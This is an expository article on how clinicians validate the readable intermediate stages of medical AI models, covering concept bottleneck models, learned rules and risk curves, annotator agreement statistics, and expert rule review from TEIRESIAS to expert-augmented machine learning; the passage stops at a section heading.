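# Doctors and other experts as checkers of the concepts and rules inside AI models

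## What does it mean for an expert to validate a model's intermediate representation?

Some artificial intelligence models turn data into a form that people can read before reaching a decision. This form is called an intermediate symbolic representation, and it can consist of named concepts, rules, graphs or structured statements. For example, a model for skin lesions may list visible features, such as "irregular margin", before it gives a diagnosis. A model for pneumonia may add up risk from a set of curves that a doctor can look at one by one. Expert validation means that someone who knows the field, usually a clinician, examines the representation, judges whether it is right and, where the design allows, changes it.

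Medicine has had readable models for decades. INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference, diagnostic programs of the 1980s, linked diseases to findings in a structure that a doctor could follow, but the programs could not learn to interpret images (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026, *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*). Neural networks can interpret images, but their inner workings are long chains of unnamed numbers. Since 2020, many researchers have tried to build models that can interpret images and that doctors can also follow.

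*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks photographs of moles taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that dermatologists use. The system looks for features typical of melanoma and reports melanoma if it detects at least two. Its output for one lesion might list grey patterns and white lines as present, black dots at the periphery as absent, and melanoma as the diagnosis.

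A conventional classifier gives the same dermatologist a single figure, such as an 87% probability of melanoma. She can agree or disagree with it, but it contains no reasoning for her to inspect. Developers often add a heat map that marks the influential part of the image. Chanda and colleagues point out that the map doesn't explain why that part mattered. If it highlights the lower left of the lesion and she finds a suspicious structure there, she will tend to assume that the structure drove the prediction. She cannot know this, because a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark may lie in the same region. These are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The list of named features gives her more specific claims to dispute, because she can look for the grey patterns and report that she can't find them.

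### What the readable stage can look like

The most important form in this field is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept is a named property that an expert can judge present or absent (or, in some versions, grade). The model, f(g(x)), consists of two functions. The function g takes the input x, such as an X-ray, and returns a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x). The function f takes only that list and returns the decision, ŷ = f(ĉ). The concept values are called a bottleneck because f receives information about the image only through them. In the melanoma system, f is a count with a cut-off at two. In the knee example of Koh and colleagues, g estimated ten findings on an X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f, a small neural network, turned them into a grade of arthritis. An expert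 can therefore read the concepts in a CBM but may not be able to follow how the model combines them.

The split produces two scores. Concept accuracy measures how well g(x) matches the true concepts, and task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) matches the true decision. The split also lets a person perform a concept intervention, in which she replaces a predicted concept value with her own and the computer recalculates the decision.

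A rule joins a condition to a conclusion. A well-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program in that project produced the rule "HasAsthma ⇒ LowerRisk". The rule is short enough that a doctor can see at once that something is wrong.

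For the same problem Caruana and colleagues built a model out of risk curves. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each measurement a curve of its own and adds up the readings:

score = b + s₁(age) + s₂(heart rate) + s₃(temperature) + …

The model then converts the total into a probability of death. The fullest version also adds a few terms for pairs of measurements. The age curve runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and older. Because the terms are added together, a doctor can delete or redraw one curve without changing the others.

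A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with two things and the relation between them, for example "consolidation – sign of – pneumonia". Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), who give this definition in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, see such symbols as a shared language for people and machines. Rafferty and colleagues used a simple graph for chest X-rays. A radiologist rated every pairing of eleven findings with six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent, and the model could put weight on a link only where the radiologist had allowed one. An enlarged heart, for instance, counts towards cardiac failure and nothing else. The links run from disease to finding:

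P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − η₁)(1 − η₂)…

Here each η is how strongly one of the patient's diseases produces the finding, and λ accounts for findings that no listed disease explains. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable diseases from the findings. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.797, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An otherwise identical model that learned all its links from data scored 0.763. On this dataset, at least, the radiologist's restrictions did not reduce accuracy and seem to have improved it somewhat.

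The newest form is structured reasoning text, in which a language model writes out what it observes and how it gets from there to a diagnosis. The benchmark in *DermoGPT* (2026), a project on dermatology language models, scores the description of the lesion, the step-by-step reasoning, and whether the diagnosis is consistent with both. *DermoGPT* calls this a "soft" concept bottleneck. In a CBM the decision can depend only on the concepts, but a language model still has access to the image while it writes the diagnosis, so the diagnosis may depend little on the written reasoning.

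### Four questions for the expert

An expert reviewing one of these representations may have to answer any of four questions, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Question | When it usually comes up | Form of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the right vocabulary? | Design | Free text, or a ranking of candidate terms | A radiologist refined the list of chest X-ray findings for Rafferty and colleagues |
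| Is this concept present in this case? | Design, when experts label training data, and again at the decision | Label or grade | Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images for Chanda and colleagues |
| Should this concept or rule count, and in which direction? | Design, or review before deployment | Rating or direct edit | "Strong", "weak" or "none" for each link; deletion of the asthma curve |
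| Is something missing? | Design, and afterwards, when a case has gone wrong | Free text, or a proposed new concept | Two diseases that share one description |

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, sort feedback by scope. Observation-level feedback, such as a radiologist's annotation of one scan, concerns particular cases, while domain-level feedback concerns the subject as a whole. Of the four questions, only the one about presence concerns a single case, so it is easy to ask repeatedly but nearly useless for finding a bad rule. A clinician could confirm the label "asthma: yes" for a thousand patients without learning that the model subtracts risk for asthma.

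Domain-level answers usually need translation before a model can use them. In Chen and colleagues' example, a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. A developer can add or remove training examples until the model shows that pattern, add a penalty to the training objective for violating it, or allow only models that cannot violate it. Someone other than the official then chooses among these methods. Editing the model directly avoids this translation. The tool in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) lets a user reshape a risk curve on the screen, for example to smooth out a sudden jump in pneumonia risk between the ages of 81 and 87.

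Experts have little time when making a decision, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for concept bottleneck models, limits how many concepts a simulated user may correct. Its results depend partly on which concepts and cases that user attends to.

The question of what is missing is hard to answer because people given a list of features tend to check the features on it. Sometimes developers can answer it by analysis before anyone uses the model. *DermKG* (2026), which studies diagnosis from skin descriptions alone, observes that if many diseases share one description, no concept-based model can tell them apart, however well it detects each concept. The analysis found a strict limit on how accurately such a model can name the exact disease, and a much looser limit on how accurately it can name the disease's category. A set of concepts that lacks information needed to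 determine the decision is called an incomplete concept set, and refining the individual concepts does not fix it.

### Right answers from wrong concepts, and the reverse

Suppose a melanoma shows two features on Chanda and colleagues' melanoma list, unusual blood vessels and radial lines at its edge, but the model reports grey patterns and white lines instead. The count is still two, so the diagnosis is correct even though both reported features are wrong.

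Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines it as a case where a model predicts labels accurately and consistently with its rules, but attaches the concepts to the wrong things. A driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and red lights for pedestrians, will still stop for both. Its labels are as accurate as those of a system that identifies both correctly, so training on labels alone gives no reason to prefer the correct system.

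Also training on concept labels, as CBMs do, should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concepts of trained CBMs back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Concept values can also carry information beyond what their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. *ReCAP* (2026) therefore recommends that developers test whether a concept-based model's explanations are correct, as well as its diagnoses. Clinicians can't be relied on to check the explanations unprompted. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning, so people probably look least closely at cases where the answer is right but the concepts are wrong.

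The asthma rule shows the opposite failure. The concept was accurate, since the patients did have asthma, and the rule matched the data. Doctors had sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model trained on those outcomes learned the effect of the treatment along with that of the illness. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have withheld the care that produced the low death rate. More test data from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because the pattern holds there too. Recognizing it takes someone who knows how doctors treat asthmatic patients after they arrive.

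Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted new risk curves to a pneumonia database from 1989 and got the same kind of result. The odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain, so better modelling has not removed the problem.

An expert can see that a rule is wrong without knowing what should replace it. The example edit in *Interpretability, Then What?* removes the asthma effect, which leaves asthmatic patients at average risk. The tool's developers call this conservative because the risk should arguably be higher than average.

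### Trust, reliance, accuracy and automation bias

People often justify readable models by saying that doctors will trust them, but "trust" here can mean trust itself, reliance or accuracy, which can diverge in experiments. Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers mostly measure it by asking users. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the model's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of the difference between trust and reliance. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it because it tends to agree with them. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Accuracy is how often the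 final decision is right.

The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues measured trust, reliance and accuracy. In it, 116 clinicians diagnosed images with the system's verdict alone and then with the verdict plus its features. The features raised trust scores by 17.5%. Reliance rose slightly, as clinicians agreed with the system on 79.5% of images, up from 77.1%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on melanomas and harmless moles, went from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that chance could explain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over an AI system without them. It is therefore still unsettled whether explanations improve diagnosis, and a rise in trust does not show that they do.

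Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the original definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, which shows that expertise is only partial protection. The percentages themselves don't carry over to an ordinary clinic, because the suggestions were simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more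 often than a product in clinical use would be.

### The case for expert checking, and what it assumes

Proponents argue that a readable intermediate stage lets people check a model rather than take it on faith. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, name three benefits: verifying that a system obeys a stated rule, tracing the steps behind a decision, and correcting a fault without retraining the whole model. They want these available throughout a system's life, from the choice of training data to the investigation of an accident. Koh and colleagues give a clinical example in which a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur, changes that one value, and gets a new grade.

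Much of the appeal is the idea that parts are easier to judge than wholes. A birdwatcher may be sure of a wing's colour but unsure of the species. Readability also helps experts find faults that nobody has thought of yet. On one of the pneumonia project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 on the area under the ROC curve, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they still judged the network too risky for patients because they could not find out what else it had learned, perhaps something similar about pregnant women.

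All this rests on two assumptions. The first is that the expert spots the error. Most experiments on correction assume this by using "oracle" corrections, which treat the stored label as the answer of a person who is always right. Koh and colleagues did so, and they describe their results on bird photographs as optimistic for that reason. Real clinicians get tired, defer to the machine, and disagree with one another about what an image shows. A large analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Scaraggi and colleagues summarise, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

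The second assumption is that the model responds properly to the correction. This held for most of the knee models, and supplying the true values for two concepts cut the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But Koh and colleagues also trained one model with very little weight on getting the concepts right. Although its concepts had the same names as those in the other models, their values had drifted away from the radiologists' meaning, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

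## Who chooses the concepts, and do experts agree on them?

Before anyone can replace a concept with its true value, someone has to decide what that value is. Experts pick the terms, and then they or other experts mark which terms apply to each training image. Choices at either step can affect the finished model in ways that a clinician reading its output can't see.

### Choosing the terms

Choosing the concepts is easiest where a profession already has an official vocabulary. Radiologists describe breast ultrasound in the terms of BI-RADS, a standard reporting lexicon. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses six fields from it: shape, margin, orientation, echo pattern, calcifications, and the appearance of the tissue behind the lump. The options within those fields make up 24 yes-or-no indicators, such as "spiculated margin".

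General dermatology has a textbook vocabulary but no agreed short list of terms. For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists with five and six years of clinical experience made such a list. Each proposed terms for the most common shapes, textures and colours, consulting a standard textbook, and both approved the final 48. They did this before looking at the images, so the list isn't tailored to one collection, but many of the terms have hardly any examples. In the larger of SkinCon's two image sources, erythema (redness) appears in 2,139 of the 3,230 images and "burrow" in five. Only 22 terms have at least 50 images there, about the number at which concept detectors stopped improving in Daneshjou and colleagues' tests. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, used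 only those 22 when they showed a SkinCon model to clinicians.

The melanoma list took more negotiation, because dermatologists use rival systems, some metaphorical and some purely descriptive, to describe what they see through a dermatoscope. Chanda and colleagues combined features from several published sources and revised the list after comments from pilot participants and annotators. A panel of board-certified dermatologists approved the German version, and two dermatologists approved the English translation. Chanda and colleagues concede that choosing one system may alienate clinicians who learned another.

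Their list has ten criteria for melanoma and eight for a nevus, or harmless mole. Most of the nevus criteria amount to the absence of melanoma features. The exception is "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma but isn't one. An expert cannot apply this criterion from the image alone, because a lesion only qualifies if it is harmless, which is what the system has to determine.

### Labelling the images

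Chanda and colleagues gave their 14 annotators the biopsy-confirmed diagnosis, so that no image would be lost to a misdiagnosis, and asked them to explain it by choosing features and outlining them. The annotators could use "melanoma simulator" because they knew the diagnosis. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the other 13 covered 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. The researchers counted a feature as present if any annotator had chosen it.

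Taking the union of annotators' labels counts a feature as present even if only one annotator ticked it. If two annotators each tick a different melanoma feature, the merged label has two features, which is enough to meet the system's melanoma rule, although neither annotator's list would have met it alone. A union also allows one annotator's habits to influence the model. One annotator chose "melanoma simulator" for most of the harmless moles, and it became the model's most common explanation for calling a lesion harmless. Many of the clinicians who later used the system did not accept this explanation.

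For SkinCon, one dermatologist labelled every image and colleagues checked some of the labels. The ultrasound protocol was the most careful of the three. A breast radiologist and a breast sonographer, with eight and nine years of experience, labelled the images independently. They saw the same images as the models but no reports, pathology results, diagnoses or model predictions, and they could mark a field "not assessable". A senior reader with 16 years of experience settled any disagreements.

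Blinding matters because a reader who knows that a lump is malignant may look harder for a ragged margin, so the diagnosis influences the label. When readers are blinded, a link between label and diagnosis is better evidence that the concept is informative. Lai and colleagues found such links in the directions the lexicon predicts. On two public image sets, the margin labels alone predicted malignancy with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.51 and 0.57 for the calcification labels.

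A model may still fail to learn good labels. On the larger public set, Lai and colleagues' models got the full margin description right in 27% of cases, while always guessing the most common description would have been right in 60%.

### How often two experts see the same features

Before the clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study saw any AI output, they picked features from the list themselves. The researchers compared their choices with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

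Dice = 2 × (features both chose) ÷ (features A chose + features B chose)

Suppose one dermatologist chooses grey patterns, white lines and black dots, and another chooses grey patterns and unusual vessels. The two lists share one feature, so the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

Across 5,165 pairs of clinicians looking at the same image, the mean overlap in the features they chose was 0.28. The median was close to zero, so about half the pairs had essentially no feature in common. Some of this probably reflects disagreement about the diagnosis, because a clinician who sees a harmless mole will mostly pick from the nevus criteria, while one who sees a melanoma will pick from the melanoma criteria.

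The mean overlap between clinicians and the model was 0.27. It was 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed nevus. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, but the model matched clinicians about as closely as they matched each other only because the clinicians' own overlap was low.

SkinCon reports much higher agreement. In one check, a dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 labels, or 97.6%. But the reviewer saw only the terms already ticked, so the check could catch wrong labels but not missing ones. In a second check, two dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch, and their labels matched SkinCon's 94% of the time.

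Even 94% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because it can include agreement on the many terms absent from an image. SkinCon's counts average about three terms per image. If two dermatologists each tick three of the 48 terms, with none in common, they still agree that the other 42 are absent, which is 87.5% agreement. If the 94% covers every term on every image, it allows about three disagreements per image, roughly the same as the average number of terms present.

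Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers each mark a rare feature on five of 100 images, and only one of those images is the same, they agree on 92 images. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 90.5, so κ is only 0.16.

Studies of how well observers agree on dermatoscopic features tend to be small. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) reports that in most earlier studies, each observer judged fewer than 50 cases. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compared dermatologists with a benchmark colleague who had more than 20 years of experience. For atypical globules, agreement with the benchmark (κ) was between 0.61 and 0.80 for two dermatologists, between 0.41 and 0.60 for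 three, and lower for one. For an atypical pigment network, it was between 0.41 and 0.60 for four and lower for two.

Agreement can vary even more between features. In *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, six evaluators looked for ten markers in high-resolution scans of skin. Kappa ranged from 0.06, for a break in the boundary between the skin's two main layers, to 0.68, for lobules, which are rounded clusters of tumour cells. On every marker, the three experienced evaluators agreed with one another more than the three novices did. A single agreement figure for a whole vocabulary would hide these differences between markers and between levels of experience.

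Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case has the same answer. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of precancerous changes in the mouth, observers agreed completely about abnormally dark cell nuclei in 91% of cases, yet kappa was 0.33. In an earlier study of the same feature, observers agreed completely in only 49% of cases, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.32. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.94 in the newer study and 0.32 in the older one. A concept's agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is.

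### What a "correct" concept is

Doctors can use a biopsy to settle whether a lesion is a melanoma, but they have no laboratory test for whether it has "grey patterns". Even terms with a measurable definition are hard to apply to photographs. A flat spot is called a macule if it is under a centimetre across and a patch if it is larger, but Daneshjou and colleagues note that judging size from an image is subjective.

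Concept accuracy measures how well a model reproduces the stored labels, and what those labels mean depends on the procedure its developers used. In the melanoma set, a label means that at least one annotator chose the feature. In SkinCon, it means that one particular dermatologist did. In the ultrasound set, it means that two readers agreed or a senior reader decided.

Concept accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. Furby and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 91% for their SkinCon model. A model that marked all 22 terms absent on every test image would score about 89%, based on SkinCon's own counts.

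The same ambiguity affects anyone who corrects the model. A dermatologist who uses the melanoma system will often see fewer features than its training labels contain, because those labels combine what several people saw. If she removes a feature that only one annotator would have chosen, her correction contradicts the stored label, even though most of her colleagues might agree with her. Experiments with oracle corrections don't reveal this problem because they take the corrections from the stored labels.

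*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in what they are labelling, and that developers should train on the whole spread of answers instead of the most popular one. That seems right for a blurred margin that competent readers could describe either way. It is less convincing for "melanoma simulator", where much of the disagreement came from one annotator's habit, or for the skin scans, where experience improved agreement. In those cases, averaging the answers would dilute some of the mistakes without removing them.

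### Ways to record doubt

Adjudication, as in the ultrasound set, gives developers one answer per field but discards the record of the dispute. Lai and colleagues plan to release only the final labels, so users of the dataset won't be able to tell an obvious spiculated margin from one that the two readers disagreed about. The "not assessable" option does at least distinguish features that are absent from those the readers couldn't judge.

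Another approach keeps every expert's answer in a soft label. If three of five pathologists see a pattern, the label is 0.6 instead of 1. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* used soft labels for the patterns that determine how aggressive a prostate tumour is. Fifty-four pathologists annotated 1,015 tissue images, and the model learned terms that pathologists had defined. The model's Dice score, which measures the overlap between marked areas of the image, was 0.713, compared with 0.691 for a model trained to mark the grades directly. On this task, preserving the disagreement and adding readable terms did not reduce accuracy.

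Annotators can also state their own confidence. People labelling a widely used set of bird photographs marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Researchers have to turn those words into numbers for a model, and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number chosen for "probably", such as 60% or 90%, could change the model's accuracy dramatically. The words also don't show which other answers the person considers possible. Someone who marks a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but be certain that it isn't rounded. In the study, spreading the doubt over every shape made corrections much less useful.

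Collins and colleagues therefore built an interface in which people select the plausible options and drag a bar to set the probability of each. Eighty-nine online participants, paid about $9 an hour, each described two birds on 28 attributes. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right, but a few were far off. On average, the participants set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, perhaps because it is less work to ignore an unlikely option and round a likely one up to 100%. They were lay people judging birds, so radiologists' errors may differ in size.

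Standard concept models performed poorly with uncertain answers. On chest X-rays, even a little simulated uncertainty made corrections much less useful. Training the models on uncertain labels partly fixed this, provided the labels weren't too vague. With the real answers about birds, some corrections still turned a right prediction into a wrong one.

Later work tries to separate doubt that arises because the model hasn't learned enough from doubt that arises because people disagree. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, apply the idea to text. Their model has five concept predictors. If these put the probability that a restaurant review praises the service at 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.80, the model reports the interval from 0.55 to 0.80. A wide interval suggests that the model hasn't learned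 enough, and the remedy is more data. A separate component learns to predict how much human annotators would disagree, and cases with high predicted disagreement go to a person. If the interval is also wide, the system abstains.

On restaurant reviews, one version's ambiguity signal correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.36 for the best older method. On a dataset of 28 emotions, the correlation was only 0.18. To learn this signal from people, the method needs a dataset that keeps individual answers, so merged or adjudicated labels like those in the melanoma and ultrasound sets would not be enough.

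### Vocabularies written by experts and by machines

Labelling is the most laborious step, but a radiologist can avoid most of it if written reports already exist. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, asked a consultant radiologist for the phrases that signal each of five chest conditions or a healthy chest. Listing them took about 20 minutes. The radiologist grouped the phrases into 17 concepts, and software searched the reports of 35,893 X-rays for these phrases, skipping negated mentions such as "no nodule". The resulting concept bottleneck model, XpertXAI, extends the group's earlier ClinicXAI, which detected only lung cancer.

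The researchers compared XpertXAI with XCBs, a method that finds concepts in the reports without an expert, and with CXR-LLaVA, a language model that writes a report from the image. The baseline, InceptionV3, is a conventional classifier with no concepts. Precision is the share of reported concepts that were correct, recall is the share of true concepts that the model reported, and F1 combines the two.

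| Model | Source of concepts | Concept precision | Concept recall | Concept F1 | Diagnosis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | Radiologist | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| XCBs | Found by machine in reports | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.792 |
| CXR-LLaVA | Free text | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | – |
| InceptionV3 | None | – | – | – | 0.740 |

The diagnosis column is the strongest evidence for the radiologist's list. The concept columns are less of a fair fight. The researchers scored every model against the radiologist's concepts, which XpertXAI had trained on and XCBs had not. They also counted XpertXAI's top two concepts but XCBs' top five, and a longer list will usually contain more false positives. (The concept F1 scores don't follow from the precision and recall beside them, either. Recalculated, they are 0.82 for XpertXAI and 0.70 for XCBs, so the order stays the same.)

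A radiologist with more than ten years of experience also rated the explanations for 60 X-rays from 0 to 3. XpertXAI got full marks on all the healthy scans and most of the cancerous ones, though it occasionally confused masses with nodules. XCBs did well on the cancerous scans but tended to report spurious findings in healthy lungs. Because only one radiologist rated the explanations, we can't tell how far a second would have agreed.

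Some of the 17 concepts also give an expert little to check. The only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what cardiomegaly means, so confirming the concept also confirms the diagnosis. The cancer concepts, such as "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where vessels and airways enter the lung), are more useful because they are evidence for the diagnosis.

Several more automated methods that Rafferty and colleagues review use a language model to propose the concepts and an image-text model to label the pictures. The language model is known to suggest properties that nobody could see in an image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead starts from features that a neural network already uses, names them, and has a model mark each concept as present or absent across grids of 25 images. These concepts should be closer to what the network detects,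 but a clinician may have no use for some of them.

Machine labels also vary in reliability. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) filters them with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets an acceptance threshold on held-out examples to keep a chosen measure of error below a chosen level. The paper measures error by whether the selected concepts point to the image's true class, cover the range of candidates, and avoid duplicates. These are sensible engineering criteria, but they can't replace an expert's screening, because "ruler" would do well on the first if rulers appeared mostly beside melanomas.

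Concepts chosen by experts don't necessarily make a model perform better. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people chose widely varying concepts, and a model did worse with these than with the concepts it had found itself. In another study they cite, participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, a limit that even SkinCon's list exceeds.

Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, tested how many of SkinCon's 48 terms a model needs. They combined four datasets into 20,411 records. Where no expert had marked the terms, they used a language model to extract them from captions. A classifier given only the terms sorted the records into nine broad disease groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for a classifier that used image features. The researchers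 could drop eight terms without a measurable loss on one metric, and 18 without a measurable loss on another. A shorter list still needs varied terms, because models restricted to shapes, colours or textures alone did much worse.

Dropping terms would save annotators' time, but the result doesn't show which ones to drop, because the remaining terms can make up for any one that is removed. Sorting lesions into nine broad groups is also much easier than diagnosing them exactly. Like any labels taken from text, the language model's labels can be wrong when a caption leaves something out. If a caption doesn't mention scale, the lesion is recorded as having none, though the writer may just not have mentioned it. Wermelinger and colleagues say that people still need to verify these labels.

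## How do clinicians review rules and risk curves that a model has learned?

A rule or risk curve affects every patient it fits, whereas a concept label concerns one image. Experts were repairing rules in medical programs well before programs learned them from data. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert find and fix faults in MYCIN, an early system that recommended antibiotics. People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand and gave each a number for the strength of its evidence.

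In Davis's worked example, MYCIN attributes a bloodstream infection to two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing. TEIRESIAS then displays Rule 184, which led to the wrong answer. The rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* when the organism has a certain shape, staining and oxygen tolerance and its broader category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says MYCIN should have identified the category, Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS lists the two rules that might have identified it and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert thinks both rules are sound and neither should have applied here, so a rule must be missing.

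The expert types in a new rule: if a primary bloodstream infection is found in a sample from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS compares it with existing rules on the same topic. Most of them also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offers to add that condition. It then reruns the case. All three errors disappear, because a second rule that needed the Enterobacteriaceae category can now supply the two missing names.

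Davis had deliberately introduced the fault by deleting a rule, and the log lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the repair. So the example shows how the mechanism works, but not how well a practising physician would use it.

Starting from a mistake makes the expert's job easier, because identifying what the program missed in one case is much simpler than listing all the knowledge it needs. But it also limits what the review can find. The rule "HasAsthma ⇒ LowerRisk" agreed with the death records, so a reviewer could find it only by reading the rules themselves, not by tracing a wrong prediction.

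### Rating rules without seeing the data

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, worked out a way for clinicians to read learned rules in bulk. The method, EAML for short, begins with gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its ends is a chain of conditions, so a program can turn it directly into a rule, such as:

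age > 75 and systolic blood pressure < 80 and Glasgow Coma Scale < 10

(The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how responsive a patient is, and a low score is bad.) The rule has the value 1 for a patient who meets all the conditions and 0 for everyone else. A regression then gives each rule r a coefficient c and adds them up:

score = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the model's coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. In the original study, it kept 126 of about 2,000 rules.

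Clinicians then rate the surviving rules on a five-point scale, judging whether fitting each rule lowers or raises a patient's risk of death. They see the typical values and ranges of the rule's variables among patients who fit it and among all patients, but not the coefficients or death rates. The researchers average the ratings and rank the rules from safest to most dangerous, then rank them again by the death rate in the data. They compare ranks because the ratings and death rates have no common unit.

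The difference between a rule's two ranks shows how far the clinicians and the data disagree about it. In the general form of the method, the researchers divide this gap by the spread of the clinicians' answers:

weight = |gap in rank| ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

Suppose the clinicians place a rule 30 places away from where the data put it. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, they mostly agree with one another, and the weight is 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60. If the standard deviation is 1.5, they are divided, and the weight is only 20. The computer then refits the model by minimising:

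prediction error + λ × (weight₁ × |c₁| + weight₂ × |c₂| + …)

The penalty on a given coefficient is therefore three times as large for the first rule as for the second, and a disputed rule keeps a large coefficient only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The number λ sets how much the clinicians' opinions count. At zero they have no effect, and at a very high value only rules with no gap remain in the model. A cruder version drops the rules with the largest gaps.

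The original study made little use of the spread. Its main test dropped rules based only on the size of the gap. A gentler variant included the spread, but also added a constant to the denominator so large that the spread could change a penalty by at most 20%. If 1.5 were the largest standard deviation in the survey, the two weights in the example would be about 4.6 and 4.0 instead of 60 and 20.

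### What the disputed rules turned out to be

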